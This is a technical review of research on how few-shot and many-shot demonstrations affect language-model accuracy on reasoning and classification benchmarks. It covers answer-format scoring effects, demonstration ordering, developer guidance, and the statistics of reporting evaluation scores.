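The newer, smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without demonstrations, while the older Qwen-7B did better with them, so size alone does not determine which models benefit. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the worked solutions in newer models' training data.

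### The same error under a different rule

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* found a similar problem on GSM8K, with ten runs per setting. Its demonstrations came from the GSM8K training set, where each solution ends with four hash signs and the answer. One scoring rule searched for that pattern, while the other prompted the model again for only the final number. The table shows the scores, in percent, from applying both rules to the same Qwen2.5-7B solutions.

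| k | Correct, using the pattern | No valid answer, using the pattern | Correct, using a second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

The last column shows that the model could already solve the problems with one demonstration, and that accuracy was slightly lower with 16. The additional examples taught it to write the hash signs, which is why the second column suggests that it needs many demonstrations to learn to solve the problems.

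Describing the answer format in the prompt greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to teach it. With one demonstration and a description of the format, only 0.7% of answers were invalid under the pattern rule, fewer than with 16 demonstrations and no description.

The next table compares prompts without demonstrations to prompts with two kinds of demonstrations. A second call extracted the answers from the few-shot outputs. Each range covers k = 1 to 16. Mathstral is a model specialised in mathematics, and "instruction" means "Let's think step by step".

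| Model | Question only | Instruction only | Training-set demonstrations | Instruction and the model's own solutions as demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 72.0–73.0 | 84.8–85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 84.5–87.6 | 91.1–91.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.3 | 81.4 | 78.0–80.2 | 81.1–84.4 |

Training-set demonstrations lowered Mathstral's accuracy by more than 10 points. Demonstrations taken from its own solutions to other problems lowered it far less, so the style of the training-set solutions probably caused most of the loss. Llama did need some guidance, since it sometimes gave an answer first and a justification afterwards, but the instruction alone helped it as much as the training-set demonstrations did.

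The paper overstates how much demonstrations lower Qwen's score. It gives 83.4% as the best score with training-set demonstrations, but its results include 87.6% at k = 4, which is 1 point below the question-only prompt rather than 5.

### Long worked solutions and reasoning models

Demonstrations may be riskier for reasoning models, which already produce long solutions of their own. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each test question, the researchers retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved problems and put DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning on them in the prompt.

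All five models did worse with demonstrations on both tests. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by roughly 6% to 16% with one demonstration and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1% to 5% with one and by 4% to 8% with three.

The paper does not specify whether these drops are percentage points or percentages of the original score, but it describes them as drops "in accuracy", which suggests points. From a starting score of 42%, a drop of 16 points would leave 26%, while a drop of 16% would leave about 35%.

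According to the setup section, all results are averages over five runs. AIME has 30 problems, which makes 150 attempts, so a drop of 6 points would mean nine fewer correct answers. A drop of that size is weak evidence for any one model, but the drops were consistent across models and grew with the number of demonstrations.

The size of the context window may explain part of the drop with three demonstrations. For AIME, a retrieved solution averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and 750 tokens of final answer. Three would take up nearly 21,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues limited the context to at most 32,000. That would leave about 11,000 tokens for the model's own reasoning, and less when the retrieved solutions were unusually long. GPQA solutions were about half as long, and the drops were smaller. A similar shortage of space had made the GPT-2 scratchpad look worse than it was. Lack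 of space is a less likely explanation for the drop with one demonstration, which leaves about 25,000 tokens free on average.

Wang and colleagues propose two other causes. One is that the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from its solution. In their example, the model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved problem used the same digits to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums near 18. The model's output then stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

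This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's conclusion is true. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even. It can't be 22, because four digits would then have to add up to 29, and the largest four add up to only 26. The difference is therefore 0, and both sums are 18. The model may have copied the idea without justifying it, but the idea did not make its answer wrong.

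The other proposed cause is that the model fails to adapt a useful strategy. In one case, the demonstration listed every pair of neighbours to work out which arrangements were forbidden. The new problem was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair had two chosen neighbours. Listing the neighbours would have shown that choosing three adjacent chairs was forbidden, but the model ruled out choosing any two adjacent chairs.

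In another case, the demonstration showed how to calculate the distance an unstable particle travels before it decays by finding its lifetime at rest, adjusting that for time dilation, and then calculating the distance. On the new problem, the model left out the adjustment and got a distance that was too short. These cases show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often or how much of the loss they cause.

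### Extracting the lesson before solving the problem

If copying is the problem, hiding the demonstration partway through should help. Wang and colleagues let the model reason with one demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before the model wrote its final answer. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-shot prompting but stayed below accuracy with no demonstration, because the demonstration had already influenced the reasoning.

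Their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), removes the demonstration earlier:

1. The model compares the two questions and lists their similarities and differences.
2. It reads the worked solution and writes down any strategies that could apply to the new question.
3. It solves the new question using those notes, without seeing the worked solution.

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds of suggesting corrections to the reasoning, reviewing them and revising. The table compares both versions with answering directly and with two alternatives that need no demonstrations: self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own solution, and self-consistency with 3 or 32 samples. The first two models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Accuracy is in percent.

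| Test | Model | Direct | Self-refinement | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | R1-Distill, 7 billion | 42.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | R1-Distill, 14 billion | 50.0 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | R1-Distill, 7 billion | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
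| GPQA Diamond | R1-Distill, 14 billion | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

In every row, demonstrations lowered scores compared with direct answering, while I2S raised them. I2S also raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, an instruction-tuned model, from 34% to 48%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA Diamond.

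The benefit of the demonstrations themselves is less clear. Self-refinement, which uses no demonstrations, beat the basic version of I2S in four of the six rows. I2S+ beat self-refinement in all six, but each I2S+ score is the best result from one, two or three rounds of revision, and the best number of rounds varied. Always using three rounds would lower two of the I2S+ scores by about 1 point or less.

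I2S beat the vote of three samples by 1 to 3 points on AIME and by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond. A vote of 32 samples, which Wang and colleagues consider roughly comparable to I2S+ in computation, beat I2S+ in four of the six rows. They matched computation in both comparisons by counting the calls that included the question, not tokens. Running I2S+ with an unrelated demonstration, or with none, would show how much the demonstrations add beyond the extra computation.

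### What developers recommend

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models from 2023 to 2025. For the strongest current models, the main public guidance comes from the companies that make them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest warning against demonstrations, reporting that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without examples.

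OpenAI's guide to its o-series reasoning models is less strict. It recommends starting without examples and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It also recommends that the examples closely match the instructions, because a conflict between the two may produce poor results. OpenAI now files this guide under its older products.

OpenAI's advice for newer models also favours short prompts. According to *Using GPT-5.6*, leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10% to 15% and used 41% to 66% fewer tokens in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. Trimming can also include cutting repeated instructions and simplifying tool descriptions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of removing demonstrations. OpenAI recommends keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. Developers can find out which examples matter by removing one group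 at a time and rerunning the same tests.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its latest models, relies on written instructions and does not recommend adding worked examples. Its closest suggestion is to provide a reference image for visual design.

Anthropic and Google are more positive about examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. A June 2026 version of the guide recommends three to five examples that resemble the real task, cover unusual cases and vary enough that the model does not pick up an accidental pattern.

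Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples, but warns that too many can make the model follow them too closely. It also says that clear examples can replace instructions, whereas Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says to always include clear instructions with examples.

Much of this disagreement comes from the different uses the companies have in mind. Anthropic and Google mainly discuss getting the right kind of output, while DeepSeek's warning comes from evaluating a reasoning model on benchmarks. A company that wants every customer complaint summarised in the same three fields may benefit from examples, even if examples would not help the model solve a maths problem. None of these guides gives accuracy figures for reasoning problems with and without demonstrations, so they do not show whether the newest models would lose accuracy as Wang and colleagues'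 models did.

### Uses that remain

Demonstrations can convey a format that is tedious to describe. In Google's example of turning restaurant orders into structured data, a model given only an instruction listed every possible item, including those with a quantity of zero. When the prompt included one example that left out unordered items, the model left them out too. An instruction may be enough for simple formats, as it was for the hash signs in GSM8K.

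Demonstrations can also define what counts as a correct answer. In another of Google's examples, a model asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms picks the longer, more detailed one. When the prompt includes two demonstrations in which the shorter explanation is the right answer, the model picks the shorter one. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* similarly illustrates few-shot prompting with three product reviews labelled positive, neutral and negative.

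Demonstrations can help even a reasoning model. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the model on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. Accuracy was 76.8% without demonstrations and peaked at 91.3% with 30, so few-shot prompting does not degrade DeepSeek-R1 on every task. The demonstrations probably helped because the line between a good review and a very good one is a matter of convention, which a model can learn only from examples or a detailed rule.

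Demonstrations also remain useful for testing base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of the demonstrations can change these models' scores substantially. On MATH-500, longer worked solutions generally improved performance, although the effect varied by model.

For harder problems, its developers switched to no demonstrations (k = 0), because demonstrations could limit how long the model reasoned. This worked for the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Super, which could solve difficult problems without examples in some of their attempts. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without demonstrations, so zero-shot tests measured their abilities less well.

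## Do dozens or hundreds of demonstrations help?

GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens usually held at most 100 demonstrations. By 2024, many models accepted 128,000 tokens and a few accepted a million or more, so researchers could try many-shot prompting, with dozens to thousands of demonstrations. How many fit depends on their length. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, calculated that 128,000 tokens hold 5,386 labelled examples from BANKING77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The same space holds only 286 to 653 worked solutions from MATH, depending on the subject.

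### The first results and a later rerun

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of prompts with many demonstrations. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. More demonstrations generally improved the model's performance, including on mathematics and on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of puzzles and language tests.

Writing hundreds of worked solutions is laborious, and *AdapShot* (2026) describes two methods from Agarwal and colleagues for reducing this work. In "reinforced" in-context learning, the model writes solutions to the training problems, and the prompt includes only the solutions that reach the right answer. In "unsupervised" in-context learning, the prompt contains problems without solutions, so any benefit must come from showing the model what kind of problem to expect.

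Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, tested the reinforced method on 16 BBH tasks with the same model and 75 labelled examples per task. Average accuracy was 74.2% when the demonstrations contained only questions and answers, and 74.1% when every example also included the model's own reasoning, right or wrong. Keeping only the solutions with correct answers raised accuracy to 79.6%, even though the prompt then contained fewer demonstrations.

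Wan and colleagues then searched for the best subset of those solutions. On separate test questions, the chosen subsets averaged 82.1% accuracy, higher than the full sets they came from. Accuracy on tracking seven shuffled objects rose from 62.3% to 95.8%.

A few influential examples can therefore account for part of the benefit of a large k. If 5% of the examples are especially useful, a random set of 8 has a 34% chance of including at least one, and a random set of 75 has a 98% chance. This would also explain why Wan and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising on some tasks but levelled off or fell on others.

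No one can rerun the original experiment exactly, because Google has withdrawn that version of Gemini. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) repeated the experiment's reasoning tests with GPT-4.1 and a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither model gained more than a point on mathematics or science questions. The later Gemini's scores, in percent, were as follows.

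| Test | 8 demonstrations | 250 or 400 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.1 | 56.7 |

The MATH-500 drop is uncertain because Honda and colleagues used 400 of the problems as demonstrations, leaving only 100 for testing. GPT-4.1's accuracy also fell, partly because it made more formatting mistakes in its answers.

On eight BBH tasks, GPT-4.1's average accuracy rose from 87.1% with 8 demonstrations to 91.0% with 100 or 150. This probably overstates the usual gain, because Honda and colleagues chose these tasks because they had shown an improvement in a first run. They also had the model summarise all the demonstrations in a short "cheat sheet" of rules. A prompt with the cheat sheet and two demonstrations scored 90.0%, which is most of the gain from the extra demonstrations, and was about one-twentieth as long.

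The cheat sheet also saved money. On one task with 100 test questions, the input cost $1.20 with 150 demonstrations and about 6 cents with either 8 demonstrations or the cheat sheet. The prompt with 150 demonstrations took 80% more time, even though the provider stored and reused the processed text.

### Steadier gains on classification

Adding demonstrations usually helps classification more reliably than reasoning. Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on prompts filled with 1,000 to 128,000 tokens of demonstrations. The table shows average scores for two of the larger models on two groups of tasks. The first group is mostly classification, and the second is mostly reasoning, including mathematics, with one summarisation task.

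| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Mostly classification | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Mostly reasoning | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | Mostly classification | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | Mostly reasoning | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

Llama's collapse at 128,000 tokens reflects trouble with long inputs in general. On mathematics problems it often got stuck repeating itself, and it made arithmetic errors that it did not make with shorter prompts.

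More demonstrations probably improve classification because a larger set is more likely to contain examples similar to the test question. On two classification datasets, Zou and colleagues kept only the 10% of demonstrations most similar to each question, and accuracy was nearly the same as with all of them. Removing that 10% instead lowered accuracy considerably.

In mathematics, by contrast, removing the most similar problems mattered little. Adding new problems helped Llama more than repeating the first few, so its improvement did not come only from a longer prompt or from seeing the same format again. On science questions without explanations, new examples were no better than copies.

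Some models make poor use of many examples even in classification. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MachineLearningLM* that accuracy on tabular data often stops improving after a handful of demonstrations. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B further on about three million synthetic prediction tasks, its accuracy rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 1,024.

Choosing the examples carefully can help too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, looked for a small set of examples that would train a small model nearly as the full data would. With 4 to 128 demonstrations, these sets beat random ones by about 4% on two large open-weight models, averaged over classification, code and sentence-parsing tasks. Every question used the same set, so the processed prompt could be stored and reused,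 which isn't possible when different demonstrations are retrieved for each question.

### From 16 to 128 worked solutions

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied many-shot prompting with chains of thought in the demonstrations. They tested reasoning on GSM8K, several subjects from MATH, and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. The demonstrations used the solutions supplied with each data set.

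On classification tasks, accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gave unstable results and often got worse. On geometry, for example, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.4% with 16 demonstrations and 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, but its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points across different orders of the demonstrations.

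Chung and colleagues report that reasoning models improved as k grew. Their detailed results, in percent, are less uniform.

| Model | Test | k = 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
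| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose by 6.9 points, or 33 more correct answers out of 479. The score first fell slightly, and the whole gain came with the last increase in the number of demonstrations. GPT-5.2 did not improve on geometry, and Qwen3-14B got worse on DetectiveQA. The best evidence for a steady rise is a repeat of the number theory test with new demonstrations in five random orders. Qwen3-14B's average score rose from 86.3% to 88.1%, 88.9% and then 91.2% as the number of demonstrations increased.

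As its geometry score rose, Qwen3-14B wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens. Chung and colleagues think it had absorbed procedures from the demonstrations and needed less deliberation. It may also have copied the brevity of the MATH solutions. With 128 demonstrations, turning off thinking mode still lowered accuracy to 65.8%.

These results don't show that demonstrations are better than none, because the tables start at k = 16. If Qwen3-14B scored 75% on geometry with an instruction alone, for example, then 16 demonstrations would have lowered its score and 128 would have recovered only most of the loss.

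### Did the models learn methods or answer formats?

To test whether models learn methods from the demonstrations, Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first problem.

| Model | Solutions in the prompt | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | The same one every time | 57.6 | 65.8 |
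| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | The same one every time | 67.0 | 70.6 |

They concluded that the models use the procedures in the demonstrations, because correct solutions did better than mismatched ones at k = 128. But the differences are only 6 and 12 questions. Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 points with mismatched solutions and 9.4 with correct ones, so most of its improvement did not depend on having the right method for each problem. Qwen3-14B gained about half as much with mismatched solutions as with correct ones.

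Answer format could explain some of the rest. The prompt asks for the final answer in a box, and the scoring program extracts it, normalises it and checks for an exact match. A correct answer can be marked wrong if it includes a unit or is written differently from the one in the data set, such as 0.75 instead of 3/4. The demonstrations showed the expected form even when their solutions were replaced, because the final answers stayed in place. In the GSM8K tests with hash signs, extra demonstrations raised the measured score mainly by teaching the answer format.

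The low scores are another reason to suspect the scoring. In Althoubi's experiments, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on scored 94.8% on MATH-500, which covers all of MATH's subjects. Any extra difficulty in geometry is unlikely to fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH-500 in Artificial Analysis' table, which means it got three problems wrong. A random 500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems should include about 48 on geometry, so even if all three errors were in geometry, GPT-5 would have got about 94% of those problems right. GPT-5.2, a later model, scored about 76% in Chung and colleagues' test.

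Geometry answers often contain roots, fractions or degree signs, while number theory answers are mostly whole numbers, and the same models scored around 90% on number theory. This is consistent with a formatting problem but does not prove one. A limit on output length could also lower scores, and shorter reasoning would then help by letting more answers finish within the limit. Rescoring the same outputs with a program that accepts equivalent expressions would show how much of the rise is due to formatting.

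The models' own solutions, even ones with wrong final answers, worked better as demonstrations than the data set's in most comparisons. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 scored 23.6% with the data set's solutions and 35.6% with its own incorrect ones. Chung and colleagues attribute this to models understanding reasoning in their own style more easily.

They also report that a model's own solutions beat those of a stronger model, but this did not hold at every k. On number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's solutions at k = 16 and 32, and better with its own at 64 and 128.

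### Similar problems can need different methods

For each test question, Chung and colleagues ranked the training questions by similarity and built separate prompts from the most similar and the least similar ones. Averaged over five models, the most similar examples worked better on BANKING77. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar ones and a set chosen without regard to similarity.

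In one of their geometry questions, a right triangle has shorter sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees. The model has to find the longer of the two parts into which the line cuts that side. The retrieved example also has a diagram of right triangles and an unknown length to find, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles, which the new problem lacks.

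Choosing demonstrations similar to the question can still help on tasks that repeat a few rules. In Honda and colleagues' BBH tests, eight similar demonstrations scored 89.1%, while eight random ones scored 87.1%. A second retrieval method, based on shared words, scored 86.9%, slightly below random selection.

### Does order matter more as k grows?

Earlier studies of classification found that the order of demonstrations matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues tested five random orders of the same demonstrations on reasoning tasks and found that order matters more as the number grows.

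When they repeated the experiment with new demonstrations, the results only partly supported this. From the smallest k to the largest, the standard deviation across orders rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry and from 0.8 to 1.4 for Qwen3-8B on number theory, but fell slightly for Qwen3-14B, from 0.9 to 0.8. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Their method for choosing an order, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS), tries to avoid abrupt changes of topic or method. It uses another model to turn each demonstration into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. If eᵢ is the embedding of the demonstration in position i, the step to it from the previous one is vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁. The turn at that position is the angle between two successive steps:

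θᵢ = arccos( vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁ / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|) ).

The angle is 0° if the sequence continues in the same direction and 180° if it doubles back. The sum of these angles is the order's total curvature. Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, those with less curvature tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.55 between curvature and accuracy.

Finding the order with the least curvature would mean comparing 128! possibilities. CDS instead treats the task as a travelling-salesman problem, the search for a short route through a set of points:

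1. It gives each pair of demonstrations a cost, which is the distance between them plus an estimate of how sharply the route would turn there.
2. It builds a round trip by repeatedly moving to the cheapest remaining demonstration, then improves the trip by swapping connections.
3. It cuts the trip at its longest link, which leaves an order with a beginning and an end.
4. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result.

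This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. Across the two models, three tests and four demonstration counts in the first results table, CDS raised accuracy in 18 of 24 cases and by an average of 1.6 points. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. GPT-5.2's geometry score with CDS peaked at 81.2% with 16 demonstrations and fell to 76.0% with 128.

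A stricter test compared CDS with an order that also kept related problems near each other but turned sharply between them. CDS scored higher in all 16 comparisons, so smoothness seems to matter as well as grouping. However, its average lead shrank from 4.1 points at k = 16 to 1.8 at k = 128, which seems to conflict with the claim that order matters more as k grows.

### Why did a few demonstrations harm reasoning models elsewhere?

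Wang and colleagues found that one to three demonstrations lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested. These models included Qwen3-8B, which improved with more demonstrations in Chung and colleagues' experiments, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the conflict. The experiments differed in almost every other respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
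|---|---|---|
| Solutions in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | Short solutions from the data set |
| Approximate length of each | 6,900 tokens for AIME, 3,100 for GPQA | 400 tokens for geometry |
| How chosen | Most similar problem | Without regard to similarity |
| Values of k | 1 to 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Compared with | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
| Tests | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond | MATH subjects, DetectiveQA |

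The two experiments compare different numbers of demonstrations, which alone could explain why their results differ. Accuracy could fall when the first demonstrations are added and recover as their number grows, and neither experiment covers both the fall and the recovery.

Retrieval is another likely cause, since similar problems also did worse in Chung and colleagues' reasoning tests.

The harm might depend on how much space is left for reasoning, because Chung and colleagues allowed the Qwen models up to 131,000 tokens, about four times Wang and colleagues' limit. Total prompt length does not explain the harm, since 128 geometry solutions total about 50,000 tokens, more than twice as many as three of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME-like problems.

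Demonstrations can also convey more about the expected answer format on MATH than on AIME or GPQA, because AIME answers are always whole numbers and GPQA answers are letters.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one demonstration helped several DeepSeek-R1 models on AIME 2024, while two or three often did worse than one. One demonstration improved the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy by 467% over a "direct" baseline. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so that baseline was below 18%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a related model with only 7 billion parameters scored 42% on AIME 2025 without demonstrations. The "direct" prompt had probably suppressed the larger model's normal reasoning. If so, much of the gain came from restoring that reasoning.

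## How should these baselines be run and reported?

When researchers compare prompts on GSM8K, the scores often differ by a point or less, so an evaluator first needs to know how far a score can move by chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

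| Test | Questions | Accuracy | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | ±1.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | ±2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 70% | ±6.4 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 50% | ±18 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model solves all 30 AIME problems, the CLT formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 89% to 100%.

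### Repeating the run

A score depends on which questions are in the test and which answers the model samples. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. With eight runs, averages can still differ by several points. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's average over eight answers per question on AIME 2024 was 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% with three random seeds.

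Repeated runs reduce only the variation that comes from sampling answers. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does. The variance of the average score is then

(1/12 + 1/(6m))/n,

where 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/(6m) from sampling m answers to each. With 30 questions, the 95% interval is ±18 points for m = 1 and ±11 for m = 10, and it never falls below ±10. Sixty-four answers to each AIME problem make 1,920 answers, but there are still only 30 problems.

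Greedy decoding doesn't avoid this limit, because it turns a question the model would get right 60% of the time into a certain success or failure. In Miller's example, that triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the interval stays at ±18 points. Cheng and colleagues gave no measure of spread because their greedy outputs were repeatable, but a repeatable score can still change with different questions or demonstrations.

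### Comparing answers question by question

If two prompts face the same questions, the evaluator can count the answers that changed. Suppose a new prompt turns 40 wrong answers right and 30 right answers wrong among GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The gain is 10/1,319, or 0.76 points, and its standard error is

√(40 + 30 − (40 − 30)²/1,319) / 1,319 = 0.63 points.

The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +2.0 points, so the new prompt could be slightly worse or usefully better. With 70 changed answers, the interval excludes zero only if the split is at least 44 to 26. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 1.17 points at 90% accuracy, nearly twice the paired value. Pairing helps because the two prompts mostly succeed and fail on the same questions.

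Pairing can detect even smaller differences when scores are averaged over repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. It was 11 points for unpaired scores, 8 for paired scores, and 2 to 4 for paired scores averaged over many answers.

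An evaluator can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. Miller considers two models on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, with a correlation of 0.5 between their chances of success on each question. With one answer per question, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. With ten, it can detect about 7. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, but the stated assumptions make the variance of the difference between questions 1/12, not 1/9, which gives 12.9 and 6.8.)

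### Choosing and reporting k

An experiment on the number of demonstrations needs to separate the effect of k from the effects of the particular demonstrations and their order. One workable design for GSM8K is as follows:

1. Set aside 500 training questions for choosing k, and take the demonstrations from the rest of the training data.
2. Draw five random sets of 16 demonstrations. From each set, use the first 1, 2, 4 and 8, then all 16, so that every larger prompt contains the smaller ones.
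3. Run each prompt with two or more demonstrations in two different orders.
4. Include k = 0, with the same instruction, token limit and description of the answer format.
5. Choose k from the results on the 500 questions, then compare that k with k = 0 on the test set, again with several sets of demonstrations.

The first four steps require 46 prompts and 23,000 answers, equivalent to about 17 passes over the GSM8K test set. Describing the answer format matters at k = 0. Without that description, demonstrations can appear to improve reasoning when they only make answers easier to extract, as happened on GSM8K.

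Choosing k on separate data prevents a biased result. Suppose six values of k are equally good, and each score has an independent random error of 0.45 points, consistent with the paired standard error of 0.63 above. The highest of the six will then be about 0.6 points too high on average. That is three times the 0.2-point gains that Cheng and colleagues saw at k = 4 and 6 and attributed to variance.

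The report should include the average score for every k and the spread across demonstration sets and orders, not only the best result. If the curve is flat within its error, the smallest k is the sensible choice because it needs the shortest prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired tests to more than two models on the same questions, an approach that also works for comparing several values of k.

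### Counting the cost

Demonstrations and samples use different kinds of tokens, so comparing their costs requires token prices. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer takes 150, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and prompt caching cuts the price of reused demonstrations to a tenth. The table gives the cost per question, measured in input tokens, when the evaluator resends the whole prompt for each sample.

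| Demonstrations | Samples | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 150 | 850 | 850 |
| 8 of 100 tokens | 1 | 150 | 1,650 | 930 |
| None | 40 | 6,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| 8 of 100 tokens | 40 | 6,000 | 66,000 | 37,200 |
| 128 of 600 tokens | 1 | 150 | 77,650 | 8,530 |

Without caching, the prompt with 128 demonstrations costs more than twice as much as 40 samples with no demonstrations, so a fair baseline for it is a vote over about 91 such samples. With caching, the prompt costs a quarter as much as the 40 samples, so a fair baseline is a vote over about 10. The uncached cost applies to any method that retrieves new demonstrations for each question.

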